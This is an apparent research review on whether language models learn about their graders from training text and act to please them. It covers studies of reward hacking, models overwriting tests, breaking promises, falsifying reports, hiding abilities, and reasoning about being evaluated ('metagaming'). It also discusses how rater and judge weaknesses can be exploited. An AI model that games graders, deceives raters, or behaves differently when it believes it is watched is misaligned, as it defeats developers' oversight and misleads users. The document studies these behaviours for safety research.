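A model does out-of-context reasoning when it acts on facts from its training documents that the prompt doesn't mention. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues tested this with invented chatbots in *Taken out of context* (2023). Some training documents said that the company Latent AI makes a chatbot called Pangolin, and others said that Pangolin answers in German. The researchers then asked the model how Latent AI's chatbot would answer "What's the weather like today?" The prompt mentioned neither Pangolin nor German, so the model had to combine the two facts to reply in German, without first reasoning in writing.

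Models failed when the training documents repeated each description in the same words. They began to succeed once the researchers added paraphrases, up to 300 for each description. Larger models did better, though questions that required two facts remained harder than those that required one. If ordinary pretraining works the same way, a rule that many people discuss in their own words should influence a model more than one that appears on a single page.

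Berglund and colleagues worried that a model might read papers about a safety test, recognise the test when it meets it, and know how to pass. If people score the answers, the model might try to be convincing instead of correct. But it would have to realise that the papers apply to itself. The researchers compare this to Brad Pitt waking up with amnesia and reading in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs daily medication. He won't look for the medicine until it occurs to him that he might be Brad Pitt.

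Facts learned this way can also affect what a model learns next. In *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), GPT-4o first learned facts about invented chatbots and then trained on examples of their behaviour. It could use the facts to infer which chatbot had produced the examples, and it learned to imitate that chatbot more readily. The smaller GPT-4o mini showed no sign of identifying the chatbots. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes earlier work in which models inferred a concept from scattered clues, none of which was enough to identify it alone. A model might work out what its grader is like in the same way, although none of these experiments tested that.

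### Documents about reward hacking

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (January 2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether training a model on text about reward hacking makes it hack more. They presented the results as preliminary. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two sets of documents. In the first, Claude hacks whenever it can, Anthropic's training environments are easy to exploit, and hacking is the most efficient way to earn reward. In the second, Claude never hacks, the environments are secure, and doing what the user wants earns the most reward. Both sets discussed reward hacking without demonstrating it and used related terms about equally often.

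The researchers trained several pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them tasks that tempted them to hack. In one task, the model had to write a highly persuasive review of a phone, and the researchers counted it as hacking if the model exaggerated the phone's features or played down reported problems.

| Model | Hacking rate without the documents | After documents in which Claude hacks | After documents in which Claude never hacks |
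|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in the series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku (base model) | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The smaller models were less consistent. The second-largest one in the series did not hack more after reading the first set of documents, and the researchers don't know why. Some of the criteria for hacking were loose, such as using "overly complex or pretentious language", so an honest answer could count as a hack. The models' written reasoning changed more clearly. The largest model reasoned about maximising reward in 0.5% of its answers before reading the documents and in 7.3% after reading that Claude hacks.

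Hu and colleagues trained the Haiku models further to see how much of this would last. They began with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of the answers, and most of the documents' effect remained. The model that had read about hacking was now more deceptive and agreed more often with users' politics. In coding tasks, it tried to overwrite the function that tested its program in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the model that had read neither set of documents. It was the only model that succeeded, in 0.03% of cases.

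The researchers also tried more realistic training: supervised learning on conversations and several versions of reinforcement learning for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Every version reduced test overwriting to zero or close to it. Nearly all also removed the increase in deception, although in one version deceptive reasoning still rose from 0.1% to 1.5%.

Subtler effects sometimes persisted. Models trained on documents about hacking still hacked slightly more after every kind of later training, though some of these differences may be due to chance. Models trained on documents saying that Claude never hacks still hacked less after reinforcement learning, but not after supervised learning. Differences in political flattery also remained in most versions. Hu and colleagues expect that a commercial developer would remove more of the effect by using both kinds of training in sequence.

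Suppressed effects may also come back. In another experiment, the researchers used supervised training to reduce reward-focused reasoning to a low level in every model. They then trained the models in an environment that rewarded both hacks and honest solutions. All the models came to hack more, but the one that had earlier been trained on documents about hacking reasoned about reward much more often than the others.

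The documents described both the training environment, for instance as easy to exploit, and Claude itself, as a model that always hacks. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two kinds of claim. A model could have hacked more because it predicted that hacking would be rewarded, or because it was imitating the character in the documents.

### Setting the grader against the developer

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, avoided that problem by writing only about what graders, users and developers want, not how models respond. They wanted to measure reward-seeking, which means that a model bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. This is different from reward hacking. A model may reward hack without any notion of a grader, because it has learned a habit of skipping difficult tests, and a reward-seeker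 may behave well as long as it believes that good behaviour is rewarded.

Contrastive synthetic document finetuning is a method for telling a reward-seeker from a model that cares what its developer or users want. Researchers train two copies of a model on documents saying that the grader and either the developer or users want different things, with the preferences swapped between the copies. One example uses quotation marks in the programming language Python, where single and double marks work equally well. The first copy's documents say that OpenAI's automated grader prefers double marks and users prefer single ones, while the second copy's say the reverse. Each copy reads about 9,200 documents, such as blog posts, internal memos and academic papers, half about the grader and half about users. The researchers then give both copies ordinary programming tasks and count how often they use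 double marks.

The difference between the copies is the grader gap:

$$\text{grader gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Here f is a behaviour, such as using double marks, and R is how often a copy shows it. G_f means the copy has learned that the grader prefers f, and D_¬f means it has learned that the opposing party prefers the opposite. The gap is positive when the model tends to side with the grader and negative when it tends to side with the opposing party.

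The researchers added the opposing party after a simpler design failed. They had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that a fictional European law required a certain coding style. The model concluded that the leadership must want to comply with the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that learns only what its grader wants could assume that users want the same thing, in which case its change of behaviour would not show whom it was trying to please.

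### Breaking a promise

The clearest results come from a test of honesty in which the model has to finish a programming task that requires a restricted editing tool. To get access, it must promise a supervisor never to use the tool. It can then finish the task only by breaking its promise.

Højmark and colleagues tested two checkpoints (versions saved partway through training) from the reinforcement learning that OpenAI used to make o3 more capable. Neither had received safety training. The researchers taught one copy of each checkpoint that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and another copy the reverse.

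| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when taught that the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when taught that the grader rewards honesty | Grader gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

For the late checkpoint, f is breaking the promise, so the gap is 87 − 9 = 78 percentage points. To compare many behaviours, the researchers replace each rate p with its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), because a rate that starts near 0% or 100% has little room to move. On that scale, the gaps are about 0.7 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one.

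The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so that rate was not the result of teaching the model that dishonesty pays. Learning that the leadership demanded honesty hardly changed its behaviour, whereas learning that the grader rewarded honesty nearly stopped it from breaking promises. The early checkpoint broke fewer promises after reading either set of documents, perhaps because both discussed honesty at length. In a second test, in which the model could falsify a company's regulatory reports, the difference between the two sets was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

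The same trend appeared in matters with no moral significance. Højmark and colleagues taught four checkpoints preferences about quotation marks and two other points of coding style, then averaged the results over 14 sets of coding tasks. The gap in the grader's favour grew during training whether the opposing party was users, the leadership or the invented European law. When they set two of those other parties against each other, the gaps changed comparatively little. The growth varied across tasks, and in one set the gap between the grader and users probably shrank.

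### Checking the measurement

To check that the method did not always point to the grader, the researchers tested it on three copies of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, training one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, it showed the user-pleasing copy leaning slightly towards the grader rather than users. The researchers blame that copy rather than the method, because the original model already favoured the grader and the training had worked less well on this copy than on the others. The training had still moved it towards users on all four sets.

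A more independent test used two models that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained on programming tasks until they learned to cheat by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues had no part in that training, and their documents never mentioned the cheating. For one choice of coding style, the average gap in the grader's favour was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in the version trained to hack. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. These figures fit Redwood's earlier impression that the training had a stronger effect on gpt-oss-120b than on Kimi.

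Better recall might explain the trend across the o3 checkpoints, since the late checkpoint mentioned the taught preferences in its reasoning more often than the early one. To check this, the researchers kept only answers in which the model correctly recalled a preference and made no mistakes about the others, and the gap still grew. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on any of the ten newer sets of tasks, and none on several, so the comparison rests on little data.

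Alternatively, the documents about graders may have been easier to believe. An automated grader that checks quotation marks sounds more plausible than a chief executive who insists on them. When Højmark and colleagues had the checkpoints rate how realistic the documents were, the late checkpoint gave slightly lower ratings to the documents about every party, so there was no sign that suspicion had grown only towards users or the leadership. They regard this as weak evidence because a model's stated rating may not reflect how much it took in from the documents.

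Chance is a less serious concern for the largest gaps. Each rate comes from a single round of document training, but when the researchers repeated one setting five times on a smaller model, the final rates ranged only from 82% to 86%. (The five sets of documents overlapped heavily, which would make the runs look more alike.)

### Why the beliefs were not in the prompt

Højmark and colleagues also tried stating the grader's preference in the prompt, which takes much less work. The models shifted towards the grader's preference, but the gap did not grow between the early and late checkpoints. Some models identified the conflict between two parties in the prompt, treated it as a test and tried to infer what the tester wanted. In one case, GPT-5.5 chose the style that users preferred because it inferred that the prompt might be a trap.

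Beliefs from the prompt also seem less firm. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept facts given in the prompt, which worked better than prompting alone. But these models gave up the facts more easily under several turns of argument than models that had learned them through synthetic documents.

Apollo and OpenAI searched about 80,000 answers for signs that a model suspected the documents were fake. They found one such answer, in which a model trained to hack wrote that what it remembered about grading might be "a red herring". A model could doubt the documents without saying so in its answer. Højmark and colleagues are also unsure whether the method will work on more capable models.

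### The limits of taught beliefs

The o3 checkpoints were not the released model. They came from one training run and had no safety training. Safety training might have strengthened the developer's influence or taught the model to hide its interest in the grader. The released gpt-oss-120b also favoured the grader, so the tendency isn't confined to unfinished models, but the researchers measured this only for coding style. They also never compared the grader's influence with that of OpenAI's Model Spec, and they acknowledge that the Spec or another influence they left out might outweigh the grader.

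The document training may also have changed the models in unintended ways. After this training, the gpt-oss-120b model that had learned to edit tests did so in only 2% of cases, no more often than the original model. But it still got an impossible test to pass in 39% of cases, compared with 16% for the original, so the training had not removed its hacking altogether.

Both studies also used far more text on a single point than a model would normally read. Hu and colleagues used 92 million tokens for one set and 150 million for the other, and placed them all at the end of pretraining, where they were likely to have the most influence. They write that this artificially made the facts more prominent. Højmark and colleagues used about 20 million tokens for each copy and left out the ordinary web text that other researchers mix in to keep a model from bringing up its new beliefs everywhere. Even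 then, models that correctly answered direct questions about the documents often failed to use those facts in their work.

Most importantly, the researchers invented the grader preferences that the documents plainly stated. The models followed these preferences, which is good evidence that beliefs about graders can steer behaviour, but no evidence that a model trained on the open web holds true beliefs about its own graders. A real guideline is usually vaguer than "the grader prefers double quotes", and the grader may apply it badly or use a different document altogether. A reward-seeking model with a false belief about its grader would change its answers and gain nothing, or even lose points. Whether training data contains real guidelines at all is a separate question.

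### Reasoning about grading during training

Models also form beliefs about grading that nobody meant to teach them. In March 2026, OpenAI published a study of "metagaming", its term for a model's reasoning about scoring or oversight outside the scenario of its task. In the original sense, metagaming is when a player in a tabletop game chooses a move because of something their character couldn't know.

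The study followed o3 through part of the same training that Højmark and colleagues later examined. Metagaming became more common in tests of both conduct and ability. In tests of conduct, the share of answers in which the model remarked that its alignment might be under evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stage of training contained no such tests. Metagaming also increased in a test where the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't fully explain the rise. The model also developed its own terms for whatever was scoring it, including "watchers" and "scoreboard".

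The model's ideas about the scoring were often guesses. In the test with falsified reports, it speculated in a single passage that a language model might be judging how believable its answer was, that a program might be classifying the text, or that the score might depend on keywords. A model can also have a reasonable general idea of graders and recognise a test of its conduct, but be wrong about what that test rewards. For example, it may conclude that the test rewards following instructions when the right answer is to refuse.

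All the checkpoints shared the same pretraining, so the documents they read there can't alone explain why the later ones thought about graders more. Similarly, Højmark and colleagues found that all four o3 checkpoints recalled the taught grader preferences almost perfectly when asked directly, but the later ones acted on them more. Reinforcement learning seems to have given the model an incentive to use what it had learned about graders. Both studies used checkpoints from the same training run, though OpenAI reports that metagaming has also increased during more recent runs.

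Thinking about the grader does not always lead a model to obey it. In several of the conduct tests, metagaming increased but the rate of misconduct ended up about where it had started. Sometimes, though, the model does follow the grader over the user. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the July study, a user asks a late checkpoint for a random odd number. A stray piece of data in the prompt describes a grader that rewards even numbers, and the model answers 4.

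The training between the late checkpoint and the released o3, which included alignment training, had mixed effects on metagaming. In the test with falsified reports, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. In an impossible programming task, metagaming only fell from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test where the model had a reason to hide its abilities, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misconduct rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the large drop in metagaming means the model learned to behave well for good reasons or only stopped writing down its thoughts about grading.

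Metagaming is much rarer in everyday use. OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in one sample and about 0.01% of conversations with its coding agent in another.

### How deep taught beliefs go

A model may state a belief, defend it and act on it in tests, yet not use it to interpret later training. Jose and Stastny (2026) found this in *Shallow Beliefs* when they tried to protect a model against emergent misalignment, a side effect of reward hacking. Models that learn to cheat on programming tests can start to behave badly in other ways, such as undermining oversight. A line in the training prompt saying that cheating is acceptable in this case can prevent this, presumably because the model then doesn't learn to see itself as a wrongdoer.

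Jose and Stastny tested whether documents could provide the same protection in advance. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents (some 200 million tokens) that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. The model appeared to adopt this view. It described reward hacking favourably, maintained that position in debates, and rated its own cheating more favourably than the original model did. The researchers then trained it on 103 programming problems whose faulty tests rewarded cheating.

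The documents gave no protection. On a combined score for bad behaviour, where higher is worse, runs with the documents ended between 0.37 and 0.55, and runs without them between 0.25 and 0.36. With the line in the prompt and no documents, models that cheated scored about as well as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened a link between hacking and wrongdoing that the model had already learned in pretraining. Even before the model learned to cheat, the documents had made it behave worse in one of the tests.

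A second experiment shows that taught beliefs can sometimes shape later learning. Jose and Stastny wrote about 19,000 documents in which models that cheat also judge moral questions by consequences. Learning to cheat made a model trained on these documents clearly more likely to reason from consequences, but did not have this effect on the original model. They conclude that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one. The cheese experiment by Li and colleagues fits this conclusion, because models had no earlier reason to connect cream cheese with affordability or with America. The difference between new and old associations may not explain Jose and Stastny's results, since they tested only one model in one training environment, and their two sets of documents differed in other ways.

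The preferences about quotation marks that Højmark and colleagues taught were probably easy to teach, because a model has little reason to expect a grader to care either way. A published guideline that conflicts with what a model has already learned about graders might have less effect, even if the model can recite it. This is an inference from a different task, and Højmark and colleagues measured behaviour straight after training on the documents, without further training.

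In *Shallow Beliefs*, models that had read the documents learned to cheat within 10 to 15 steps in nearly every run, sooner and more reliably than models that had not. Jose and Stastny attribute this to the documents giving the models both knowledge of particular hacks and a favourable view of hacking. But the training prompt described the hacks to every model, so the favourable view may account for most of the difference.

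## Whether knowing the guidelines replaces knowing what persuades people

Højmark and colleagues taught models what a grader wanted through thousands of invented documents. A model trained on the open web would have to learn this from real guidelines. Such knowledge could replace knowledge of what persuades people only if five conditions held:

1. The guidelines were public before the developer collected the training data.
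2. The model can recall them.
3. The model is disposed to use them when it writes an answer.
4. The grader follows them.
5. They are specific enough to guide the answer.

If one of these fails, a model may still exploit its grader, but it will be relying on something else.

### Which guidelines were public in time

Before rubrics became common in training, people who build tests for language models worried about a related problem called contamination, in which a model's score overstates its ability because the test's questions or answers were in its training data. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (Sainz, Campos and colleagues, 2023) adds guideline contamination, in which the model was trained on the instructions written for the people who labelled the data. Detailed guidelines contain examples, and they are often free online even when the data is not, as with ACE05, a dataset for extracting information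 from text. The paper says that a model exposed to the guidelines has an advantage, but it does not measure that advantage.

Later work has mostly adjusted the definition, and the size of the advantage is still unknown. The definition in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures* (2024) includes instructions for people who evaluate the model, which brings the idea close to rater guidelines. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2024) treats the idea as prior understanding of the task. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) reports experiments that pretrained models from scratch on data containing test material, but that material did not include guidelines.

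Several documents about grading have been public long enough for recent models to have been trained on them. Google published its search guidelines in 2015, and OpenAI published its Model Spec in May 2024. OpenAI said at the time that it intended to use the Spec as guidelines for the researchers and trainers who work on RLHF, so the document was also meant to guide raters. Anthropic's constitution has been public in its present form only since January 2026.

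The instructions that contractors receive are usually confidential, though some have leaked. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Scale AI, which supplies human feedback, kept client material in Google Docs that anyone with the link could open. Business Insider reviewed 85 of these documents, including at least seven confidential manuals on Google's chatbot Bard. Futurism reports that the magazine Inc. found safety guidelines from Surge AI, another supplier, on subjects such as medical advice and hate speech.

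A leaked document may not represent the developer's own standard. Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites* reports that Surge AI also left in an open folder a spreadsheet of sites that workers on Claude should use or avoid. According to beSpacific's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used*, Anthropic replied that Surge AI had made the spreadsheet without Anthropic's involvement. There is also no evidence that any of these files reached a training set. A web crawler won't necessarily find a document that anyone with the link can open.

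Models know general specifications and search guidelines from pretraining, but they seldom know the instructions that chatbot raters use. They almost never know a rubric written for a single prompt, at least while that rubric is in use. A model may also know an older edition of a document than the one its graders use, because pretraining data is often months old by the time reward training starts and developers keep revising their documents.

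### What a model can recall

Production models can store very long texts. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered long, nearly word-for-word passages from several books, and whole books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a few cases. But the researchers mostly chose books that another model was already known to have memorised. Models recall less famous documents less accurately. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), researchers asked Claude Opus 4.7 about 180 papers. It claimed to recall 14 of them, but its answers for the size of the main effect weren't close to the published figure for any of the 14. A model could likewise recognise the title of a set of guidelines and be wrong about the rules.

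A model may have learned a text even if it fails to recite it. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) found that finetuning a model on one author's books could make it recite memorised passages by unrelated authors. A model can also exploit a grader if it knows only the gist of a rule.

Remembering a text may also do little to improve performance. *ALIAS* (2026) trained models on files in TLA+, a language for specifying how software should behave, without the accompanying task descriptions. In 106 of 110 tasks, a model that had seen the file gave it a higher probability than one that had not. But when asked to write the specifications, the model that had seen the files was right 14.2% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the one that had not, a difference that could be due to chance. The files were answers to the tasks rather than guidelines, so the result is only an analogy.

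Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, came closer by using real codebooks, the instructions that political scientists write for human labellers, with definitions and examples of each label. Halterman and Keith put entire codebooks in the prompts of four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, so the models did not have to recall anything, but they still had trouble following the instructions.

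A possible reason is that a model ignores the definition it is given and uses its general idea of the concept instead. Definitions can differ between projects, as when one counts a rally in support of a politician as a protest and another excludes it. Training on examples labelled by people improved performance by up to 55%. Current models follow long instructions much better than these models did, but the same problem could affect a model that has only a memory of the instructions.

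### The document recovered from Claude

The best evidence that a model can recall guidance about its own conduct comes from Claude Opus 4.5. *Claude 4.5 Opus' Soul Document* (Willison, 2025) describes how, on the day the model was released, Richard Weiss asked it for its system message (the instructions a developer places at the start of a conversation). The reply included a section called "soul_overview". Models often invent such sections, so Weiss regenerated the reply ten times. The text stayed the same except for one dropped parenthesis.

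Weiss recovered about 14,000 tokens by having several copies of the model reconstruct the text together, according to The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character*. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that it was based on a real document and that Anthropic had trained Claude on it, "including in SL" (supervised learning). She said the extractions weren't always completely accurate but most were faithful. Willison's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) notes that the constitution Anthropic published the following month is over 35,000 tokens long. Anthropic was still revising the document when Weiss recovered it, so the difference in length doesn't measure what the model had forgotten.

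The episode is weak evidence about what models remember from pretraining on the open web, because Anthropic had not yet published the document and had deliberately trained the model on it. A model may remember a page much less well if the page appears only a few times among trillions of words of other text.

Models can memorise post-training data even when nobody intends it. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, prompted open models with only the formatting that marks the start of a user's turn, which developers normally introduce after pretraining. The models often produced close copies of their finetuning data. One model trained by reinforcement learning reproduced some of its training questions word for word, although that method rewards answers and doesn't directly train a model to predict questions. Training had raised the probability of the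 model producing some questions from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵.

Barbero and colleagues also found that models were more likely to memorise a finetuning example if similar material had appeared earlier in training. So a finished model's ability to recite a rule doesn't by itself show when the model learned it. To find out, someone would have to search the training data or put the same question to a copy of the model saved at the end of pretraining.

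### How o3 came to name a grader

OpenAI's o3 sometimes mentioned an "OpenAI autop grader" in its reasoning, and the source of this term is similarly uncertain. If a grader of that name exists, o3 might have learned the name in pretraining or later training. The model might also have made up the term.

One of the researchers who had studied o3's reasoning found that o3 almost never used the term "autop" at the start of the reinforcement learning meant to make it more capable, but used it significantly more during that stage. The researcher leaned towards thinking the term was loose shorthand, because o3 used it for various things, including "autop-run" for something like a program that runs tests.

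OpenAI documented a similar drift in how o3 used another word. In five tests of conduct, o3 used the name "Redwood", apparently from the safety organisation Redwood Research, more often than "OpenAI". It used the name for almost anything to do with deception, evaluation or alignment, even in scenarios about mining or drug quality.

The comparison makes shorthand the more likely explanation, but it doesn't show where the term came from. Reinforcement learning could have made o3 more likely to use a word it had already learned in pretraining. Wherever the term came from, a grader's name would not reveal what the grader rewards.

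A model can also form ideas about its grader without having read about it. In *SCARCE* (2026), coding agents bid for time to finish their work. When the time left was exactly zero, some agents running on the model GLM-5.3 suspected a test. One reasoned that "the graders likely check" whether it would request time it couldn't use. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that found a grading file in its workspace and added unrelated code because the file checked for it. The file was more useful to that model than published guidelines because it contained the actual test.

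### Whether models use the rules and graders follow them

A model can recall a rule without using it. The grader gap shows that some models act on taught beliefs about graders, especially late in reinforcement learning. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of their attempts and aimed their final action at the grader in 39% to 42%. But Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as varying with the task. A model might think about graders in programming work that resembles its training, but in ordinary conversation rely on what usually satisfies users. If so, the disposition to act on beliefs about graders is best established where a program or a judge gives the score, and less well established in conversations that people rate.

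Whether graders follow the guidelines depends on who they are. Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*, quotes the Guardian's account of a trained rater who worked on Google's Gemini. For each prompt, she chose the answer that fitted the guidelines better, then rated it by the violations it contained. Grading like this is close to what would be needed for knowing the guidelines to replace knowing what persuades people, though workers in the same account also complained about the pace.

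Even diligent raters may use guidance that no public document contains. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) included the part of the company's reviewer guidelines on political and controversial topics. It also described weekly meetings in which the company answered reviewers' questions and clarified the rules. A model that had read the published part would have missed those clarifications.

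The same post shows why public guidelines are often too general. OpenAI said it could not write detailed instructions for every input, so it gave reviewers broad categories and high-level advice, such as not to take a position on controversial topics. OpenAI also leaves some internal policy distinctions out of its Model Spec, and Anthropic allows for supplementary guidelines on matters such as medical advice and cybersecurity. A general document can still help with tone, refusals and structure, but it won't supply the particular facts that a rubric for one question rewards.

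### The argument for substitution, and its limits

A rulebook shows what a grader will check, and a model may need nothing more if the grader is a language-model judge with a rubric. What persuades people doesn't always persuade these judges, and vice versa. Flattery swayed the language-model judges tested by Bharadwaj and colleagues but not the people, and the judge in *OPD Before RL* gave full marks to empty claims of compliance. Expertise in human psychology would have been little help in predicting either weakness.

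The argument that knowing the guidelines can replace knowing what persuades people is much weaker when people give the scores. Crowd workers may never read the guidelines, and trained raters still have to judge claims they can't check. The evidence on judges doesn't specifically favour published guidelines either, because a policy that scores higher when a judge is lenient is exploiting a habit that no guideline lists.

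A compromise would be that guidelines show which qualities an answer should appear to have, while knowledge of persuasion shows how to make it appear to have them. The human study by Wen and colleagues fits this well, since the raters wanted correct answers and invented evidence made wrong ones look correct. The fake author biographies on websites that marketers described also fit, since Google's guidelines listed expertise as desirable and spammers already knew what a credible expert looks like.

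A writer doesn't always need both kinds of knowledge. If a rule sets the number of paragraphs, the rater can count them, so the writer only needs to know the rule and has nothing to fake. Knowing what persuades people is enough when the rater ignores the rules. Having both should help most when a conscientious rater has to apply a criterion that is hard to verify, such as factual accuracy under a time limit. This is an inference, because none of these cases varied what the writer knew.

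Reward can also teach an exploit to a model that knows neither the guidelines nor what persuades people. The policies in CHERRL had read plenty of human writing, but nothing in it could have revealed the arbitrary bonus they learned to exploit. How soon they found the bonus depended partly on how discoverable it was. After enough training, a model that knew the guidelines and one that found the same exploit by chance might give identical answers, so finished models are poor evidence of how much prior knowledge contributed.

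### Four kinds of grader

Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* distinguishes workers who label general data from experts who label material in their own subject. Training and written instructions also matter, so the table below compares four kinds of grader. The middle column draws on the experiments described earlier, and the last column is all inference.

| Grader | What the evidence shows | Knowledge that should help a model more |
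|---|---|---|
| Crowd worker | Assertive answers hid factual errors, and workers often skip complex guidelines | Persuasion |
| Trained rater | One team's ratings matched those of a more experienced team 91% of the time | Guidelines, except where the rater can't check a claim |
| Expert | Agreement was high on some visible features, and longer answers may have gained an advantage in overall comparisons | Guidelines for visible features, persuasion for overall impressions |
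| Judge with a rubric | Judges gave credit for partial matches and for bare claims of compliance | Guidelines, if they resemble the rubric |

Knowing the subject may help a model more with expert raters than knowing either the guidelines or what persuades people. With judges, it is probably most useful to know the judge's habits, which a model can learn from reward or perhaps from published research on how judges fail.

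### An experiment to separate the two

No published study seems to have directly compared knowing the guidelines with knowing what persuades people. Højmark and colleagues came closest, but they varied only what models believed graders and other parties wanted. A direct test would train four copies of one model, one on the guidelines, one on findings about persuasion, one on both, and one on neither.

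Any ordinary model already knows a good deal about people, so even the copy with neither kind of knowledge would understand some persuasion. Pretraining a small model from scratch on text that leaves out advice on rhetoric, sales and psychology would reduce this problem but not remove it, because ordinary dialogue also shows how people persuade one another. Knowledge of the guidelines is easier to control, since the experimenters can invent a rule. For example, they might require every answer to include a check that readers can carry out themselves. The rule has a sensible purpose, but a model could technically satisfy it by suggesting a useless check.

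The documents should state each fact in many different ways, because repeating the same wording failed in experiments by Berglund and colleagues. All four copies should train on the same amount of text, with neutral documents making up the difference. Documents can change behaviour just by making a subject more prominent, as may have happened with honesty in the early o3 checkpoint, so the neutral documents should also discuss answering questions and being graded, without revealing the rule or what persuades people.

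The experimenters would then test each copy's recall and train it separately against two groups of people: instructed raters, who would study the guidelines and pass a test on them, and uninstructed raters, who would choose the answer they preferred. Because training needs many thousands of scores, a reward model fitted to each group's choices would have to provide most of them. New raters from the same group should judge the answers at intervals, so that the experimenters don't mistake the reward model's errors for people's preferences.

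If the questions have known answers, the experimenters can measure exploitation as E, the share of wrong answers that raters accept. They can then calculate whether the two kinds of knowledge reinforce each other:

$$I = E_{\text{both}} - E_{\text{guidelines}} - E_{\text{persuasion}} + E_{\text{neither}}$$

Suppose raters accept 20% of wrong answers from the copy with neither kind of knowledge, 30% from the copy with only the guidelines, 35% from the copy with only knowledge of persuasion, and 60% from the copy with both. Then I is 60 − 30 − 35 + 20 = 15, so having both raises acceptance by 15 points more than the two separate gains combined. If each kind of knowledge can do what the other does, I will be negative. For the guidelines to replace knowledge of persuasion, the copy with only the guidelines must also do about as well as the copy with both.

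The experimenters should take these measurements before reward training and often during its first steps, since every copy may eventually learn the same tricks from the reward. They should also record how many answers are wrong, because a copy could deceive raters with a larger share of its wrong answers and still give fewer wrong answers overall.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The guidelines copy matches the copy with both and beats the persuasion copy, but only with instructed raters | Guidelines can replace knowledge of persuasion when raters follow them |
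| The same happens with uninstructed raters | The rule probably describes something people already like |
| The persuasion copy matches the copy with both, even with instructed raters | Instructions don't protect raters from persuasion, and knowing the rule adds little |
| The copy with both does much better than either of the others | Guidelines supply the target and persuasion supplies the means |
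| The copies differ at first but soon become equally exploitative | Prior knowledge gives a head start, and reward supplies the rest |
| The copies never differ, although the recall tests went well | The models know the material but don't use it, or it doesn't help |

Each arrangement would need several runs, because a lucky discovery early in training could look like an effect of the documents. The researchers would also need more than one invented rule. A rule that readers dislike would make guidelines look less useful with uninstructed raters, and a rule that is easy to fake would make guidelines look more useful with all raters.

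A cheaper first version of the experiment could replace the instructed raters with a model judge that has the guidelines, and the uninstructed raters with one that doesn't. This would test whether documents about grading give a policy a head start against model judges, but not whether those documents replace knowing what persuades people, because model judges would have different weaknesses from human raters.
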